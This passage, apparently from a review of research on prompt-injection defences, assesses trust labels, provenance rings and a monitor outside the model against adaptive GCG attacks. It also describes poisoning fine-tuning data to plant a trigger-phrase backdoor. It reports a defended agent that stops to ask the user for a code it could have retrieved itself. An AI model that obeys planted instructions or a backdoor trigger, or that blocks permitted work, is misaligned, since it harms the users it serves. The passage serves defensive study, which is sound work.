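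*Semantic Overlays* adds trained annotations to spans of text while the model's own weights stay frozen. Without the annotations, 500 steps of GCG broke all 50 test items, almost always at the first step. With them, it broke 36 items, and the median break came at step 69. Training the annotations on GCG attacks blocked those attacks but not new ones. Training against an attack that changed the tokens' input vectors directly, without needing to match real words, worked better. After about three hours of this training on eight GPUs, GCG broke 7 of the 50 items (14%, 95% interval 7–26%).

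### Defences with only static tests

ASIDE is missing from the table because Zverev and colleagues tested it only against static attacks. Zhao and colleagues describe one test of their learned delimiters as adaptive. The attacker in that test knows the delimiters and the prompt layout, but only inserts five handwritten patterns and never optimises text against the model.

In the AIR experiments, static attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against every defended model that Kariyappa and Suh trained, but GCG succeeded between 1.6% and 88% of the time against the same models. Results from static attacks are therefore weak evidence of how well ASIDE and the learned delimiters would withstand GCG.

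### How much a failed search proves

A low success rate under GCG may only mean that the search was poor. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compared GCG, which uses gradients to pick token replacements, with a version that picks them at random. On a Qwen model, the random version did about as well and sometimes better. The gradient apparently helps little on that model, so a better search might succeed where GCG fails.

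*CounterSteer* (2026) is unusually careful about this problem. Its defence steers hidden states away from obeying injections, and the researchers gave the attacker the exact steering vector and strength. In 52 cases, GCG produced no successes that the researchers could attribute to the optimisation. But the attack also failed its positive control, because on the undefended model the optimised text did no better than plain injections, which succeeded in 26 of 52 cases.

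A second version of the attack tried to insert an attacker's value into a tool call that the user wanted. The search rewarded the model for making the call immediately, but in all 306 real compromises of this kind that the researchers had observed, the model reasoned first. Because the search may have targeted the wrong behavior, they declined to describe the result as white-box robustness.

Resistance to one white-box attack also may not extend to another. *SecPO* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a new objective instead of DPO. GCG's success rate fell from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the success rate of an attack that targets the delimiters and uses the model's embedding weights rose from 9.7% to 10.6%.

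### Whether a label that text cannot change is enough

Zhang and colleagues attribute their white-box results to how the label is assigned. The application assigns the ring according to the text's source, so rewording the text leaves the ring unchanged. The attacker therefore has "no gradient signal that can shift a Ring 3 token's provenance". Zverev and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker who controls an email cannot prevent ASIDE from rotating its tokens. This protects the user's passwords only if the application gives the email the right label, the text keeps that label, the label still has an effect in later layers, and the model never obeys text that carries it.

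Ordinary software assigns the trust labels, and it can assign the wrong label if lists are misaligned or the tokenizer is badly configured. If the software works, an attacker can't change the label within a single exchange. The protection is weaker over several turns, because when a Provenance-Aware Transformer copies a planted command into its own summary, the command moves up to Ring 1. The experiments on AIR and ASIDE cover only single exchanges, so they don't test this weakness.

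Some evidence suggests that an input label still affects hidden states in later layers. Zverev and colleagues ran ASIDE and the standard model on the same examples and compared the last token's hidden states. Their cosine similarity started near 0, rose to 0.8 by layer 8 and fell to about 0.7 at the end. When segment embeddings replaced ASIDE's rotation, the similarity to the standard model passed 0.9 by layer 9. The ASIDE model had evidently not learned to undo the rotation. But a lasting difference in hidden states doesn't imply that the model refuses commands.

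The argument fails on the last requirement, that the model never obeys text with the untrusted label. Let $x$ be the attacker's text, $c$ its fixed label and $y^*$ the reply the attacker wants. The attacker searches for the text that minimises

$$L(x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x, c).$$

The label $c$ is a constant in this formula, so the attacker can't choose a different one. But $L$ still depends on $x$, and its gradient with respect to the text's input vectors is generally not zero. The model would be secure only if $p(y^* \mid x, c)$ were small for every possible $x$, which depends on the whole trained model.

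The searches still make progress when the label is fixed. Kariyappa and Suh found that the attacker's loss fell as GCG ran, even against AIR. On the 14 items that survived the attack in *Semantic Overlays*, the loss fell from 23–45 to 1.4–13. If this is the negative log-probability of the whole target phrase, a loss of 23 means a probability of about one in 10 billion, and a loss of 1.4 means about 25%. The random search on Qwen shows that an attacker doesn't need gradients.

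A trust label reduces a command's influence without eliminating it. In every row of the table, the optimised attack got some commands past the labels. Even without optimisation, ASIDE sometimes carried out planted requests, and it did so nearly twice as often when the data label was removed from them.

In a Provenance-Aware Transformer, the attacker has to overcome an attention bias. In the earlier example, a bias of −4 lowered the attention weight on the planted word "send" from 0.58 to 0.05. The word's content score was 3. An attacker who found a wording with a score of 7 would cancel the bias exactly, and the weight would become

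$$\frac{e^{7-4}}{e^2 + e^{2-4} + e^{7-4}} = \frac{20.1}{27.6} = 0.73.$$

This is higher than the original 0.58, because the bias still suppresses the harmless word "loft".

A developer could rule this out with a large enough bias. Normalisation limits how large a content score can get. If every score lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the model can also attend to at least one permitted token, then a page of $n$ tokens gets at most a share

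$$n\,e^{2M - \delta}$$

of the attention, where $\delta$ is the size of the bias. Keeping a page of 2,000 tokens below 1% would take a bias of about $2M + 12.2$. That would be a real guarantee about attention at that layer, as long as training had not weakened the bias, but the model could then read almost nothing on the page.

Pant and colleagues prove that a shared pipeline cannot guarantee that rewording untrusted text never changes a decision. Part of the proof relies on trusted and untrusted text sharing the same vectors, which makes it impossible to recover the source without error. Token labels can avoid that problem at the input. Another part needs only some attention from the decision to the untrusted text, so it still applies when a finite bias makes that attention small but not zero. The rest of the proof relies on the fact that a finite training set can't certify the model's behaviour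 on every possible rewording.

The theorem doesn't predict how often attacks succeed. It also doesn't cover designs that use hard attention masks, separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or a policy engine outside the model.

### Which words carry the untrusted label

Another problem with the results for Provenance-Aware Transformers is that Zhang and colleagues put only the planted command in Ring 3 during training. An application that could locate the command could delete it instead of labeling it.

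It matters whether the test sets are labelled the same way as the training data. The SEP test examples presumably are, because they were built the same way. For the other three sets, Zhang and colleagues do not state which words they put in Ring 3. In a separate test with harmful requests, they put the request in Ring 3 and the ordinary task in the other rings, so they may have put only the attack in Ring 3 in these three sets too. Both white-box attacks used two of these sets, so the labelling behind the 1.44% and 1.56% in the table is also unclear.

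Neither possibility supports a strong conclusion about real assistants. If only the attack was in Ring 3, the labels showed the model which text was the attack, which no application would know. If the whole passage was in Ring 3, the labels were realistic, but it is unclear whether the model could still do its job. In two of the three sets, that job is to classify the passage, for instance as spam or by its sentiment. A model that ignored everything in Ring 3 would resist the attack but would be unable to classify the passage. Zhang and colleagues report how often the attack succeeded but not how often the model classified the passage correctly.

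The tests of AIR and ASIDE were more realistic in this respect, because the untrusted label covered all outside data, including the harmless part the model needed for its task.

An application could use a detector to find suspicious sentences and put only those in Ring 3. For sources of mixed trust, Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest mildly suppressing the whole source and handling whatever a detector flags more strictly. The easiest attack might then be to fool the detector, since a command it missed would stay in the permitted text, where the label would give little or no protection.

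### Losing useful text along with the attack

Under Zhang and colleagues' security goal, Ring 3 text may influence the reply, but not as an instruction. The attention bias can't make that distinction because it applies to every word in the ring.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from facts would not be enough for agents, because some instructions in tool outputs are legitimate. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, give the example of a website that asks the visitor to enter a code sent by email. They studied models that were trained to resist injections but had no token labels. In one task, the user told an agent to change a password and finish without further help. The original model retrieved the verification code with its tools and completed the change, but the defended model stopped and asked the user for the code.

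Dhouib and colleagues attribute this failure to one-sided training. The examples teach the model to ignore commands planted in tool outputs, but do much less to teach it to follow useful guidance there. To address this, they generate tasks that depend on such guidance and plant commands in some of the tool outputs. They then train the model to match the original model's next-token probabilities on the clean task, whether or not commands have been planted.

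On AgentDojo, this reduced attack success against Gemma 4 12B from 39.5% to 1.0%. Without attacks, the model's task completion fell by 1 point, compared with 7 points for an equally robust earlier defence. Under attack, it completed 80.5% of tasks, up from 64.0%. But Dhouib and colleagues limit their threat model to static attacks, chosen without reference to the defended model, so the 1.0% doesn't show how often an optimised attack would succeed.

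Source labels alone can't solve this problem, because the verification code and a planted command can arrive in the same tool output with the same label. To tell them apart, the model has to judge from the content whether acting on each one serves the user's request.

### Poisoned training data

The white-box attacks above leave the trained model unchanged, but an attacker who can contribute to the training data can plant a backdoor. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, poisoned 2% of 100,000 fine-tuning examples, which taught the model to follow an embedded instruction whenever a particular trigger phrase accompanied it. An attacker could introduce such examples through a public dataset or hired annotators.

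Chen and colleagues then applied one of two standard defences, StruQ or SecAlign, to the poisoned models. Both use delimiters to separate instructions from data and train the model to ignore commands in the data, StruQ with supervised fine-tuning and SecAlign with DPO. In a test where the attacker wanted the model to produce a phishing message, ordinary attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time against SecAlign. Attacks with the trigger succeeded 97.8–98.2% of the time against SecAlign and 96.4–100% against StruQ, across three open models.

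The defensive training came after the poisoning and didn't contain the trigger, so it did little to teach the model to stop responding to it. The same could happen in models with token labels, which Chen and colleagues did not test. Kariyappa and Suh also train on ordinary tasks first and on attacks second, and the first stage for Provenance-Aware Transformers uses examples from public collections. A strong attention bias might block the trigger along with the rest of the page, but an added vector doesn't prevent the model from responding to it. A GCG test could easily miss the problem, since nothing directs the search towards the attacker's phrase.

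### A rule enforced outside the model

Shkolnikov avoids relying on the model to respect the label. A separate program, the monitor, decides which task the model performs and whether an action may go ahead. The task comes from the most trusted level present. An action goes ahead only if

$$\min_{i \in K} r_i \ge \theta,$$

where $K$ is the set of inputs that control the action, $r_i$ is the trust level of input $i$, and $\theta$ is a threshold that the operator sets. Adding a web page to $K$ can lower the minimum but never raise it. The page can therefore cause the monitor to block an action, but it can't authorise one, whatever its text says.

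Shkolnikov checked 8,729 configurations of inputs by computer and found no case where a less trusted input changed the task or authorised an action. A further proof extends this result to chains of any length, because combining inputs never raises the trust level. The guarantee rests on the proof, and the attacks he ran add little to it. None of the 12 attempts triggered an action, but if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 22%.

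The proof assumes that the operator is honest, that the application labels inputs correctly, and that neither the monitor nor the software carrying out actions has been compromised. It assumes nothing about the model, so even a supplier who trained the model to help an attacker could not use it to authorise an action. Poisoned training data would change the model's output without affecting which actions the monitor permits.

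The proof does not cover what the model writes, which Shkolnikov only measures. A cleaning step first removes commands from less trusted text, and labelled blocks then mark which sources outrank others. This raised the share of static injections that a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model resisted from 27% to 94%, while the quality of its ordinary answers fell from 77% to 73%. In one failure, the model wrote a haiku instead of summarising the relationship between two characters.

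The system resisted adaptive attacks in 87% of 30 scenarios (95% interval 70–95%). The rate was the same against an attacker with a replica of the cleaning step and one that saw only the system's answers. A second language model proposed the attacks, with up to 10 tries per scenario, so the 87% isn't comparable with results from attacks that run GCG for thousands of steps.

In the insulation page example, the monitor would block the hidden sentence's request to send the passwords, unless something the user or operator had authorised covered sending them. The page could still distort the summary, and a reader might act on a false claim or follow a malicious link in it.

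Actions that use a value from untrusted text are harder to secure. *CounterSteer* describes attacks in which the agent makes the call the user wanted but with a value the attacker chose, and plain injections of this kind still succeeded 3.0–6.1% of the time against its defence. For example, a user might ask the assistant to pay an installer's deposit into the account listed on a web page. If the account number counts as controlling the payment, the monitor blocks a payment the user asked for. If it counts as content, the money goes to whatever account the page's author chose. The proof holds in both cases because it assumes the division between control and content.
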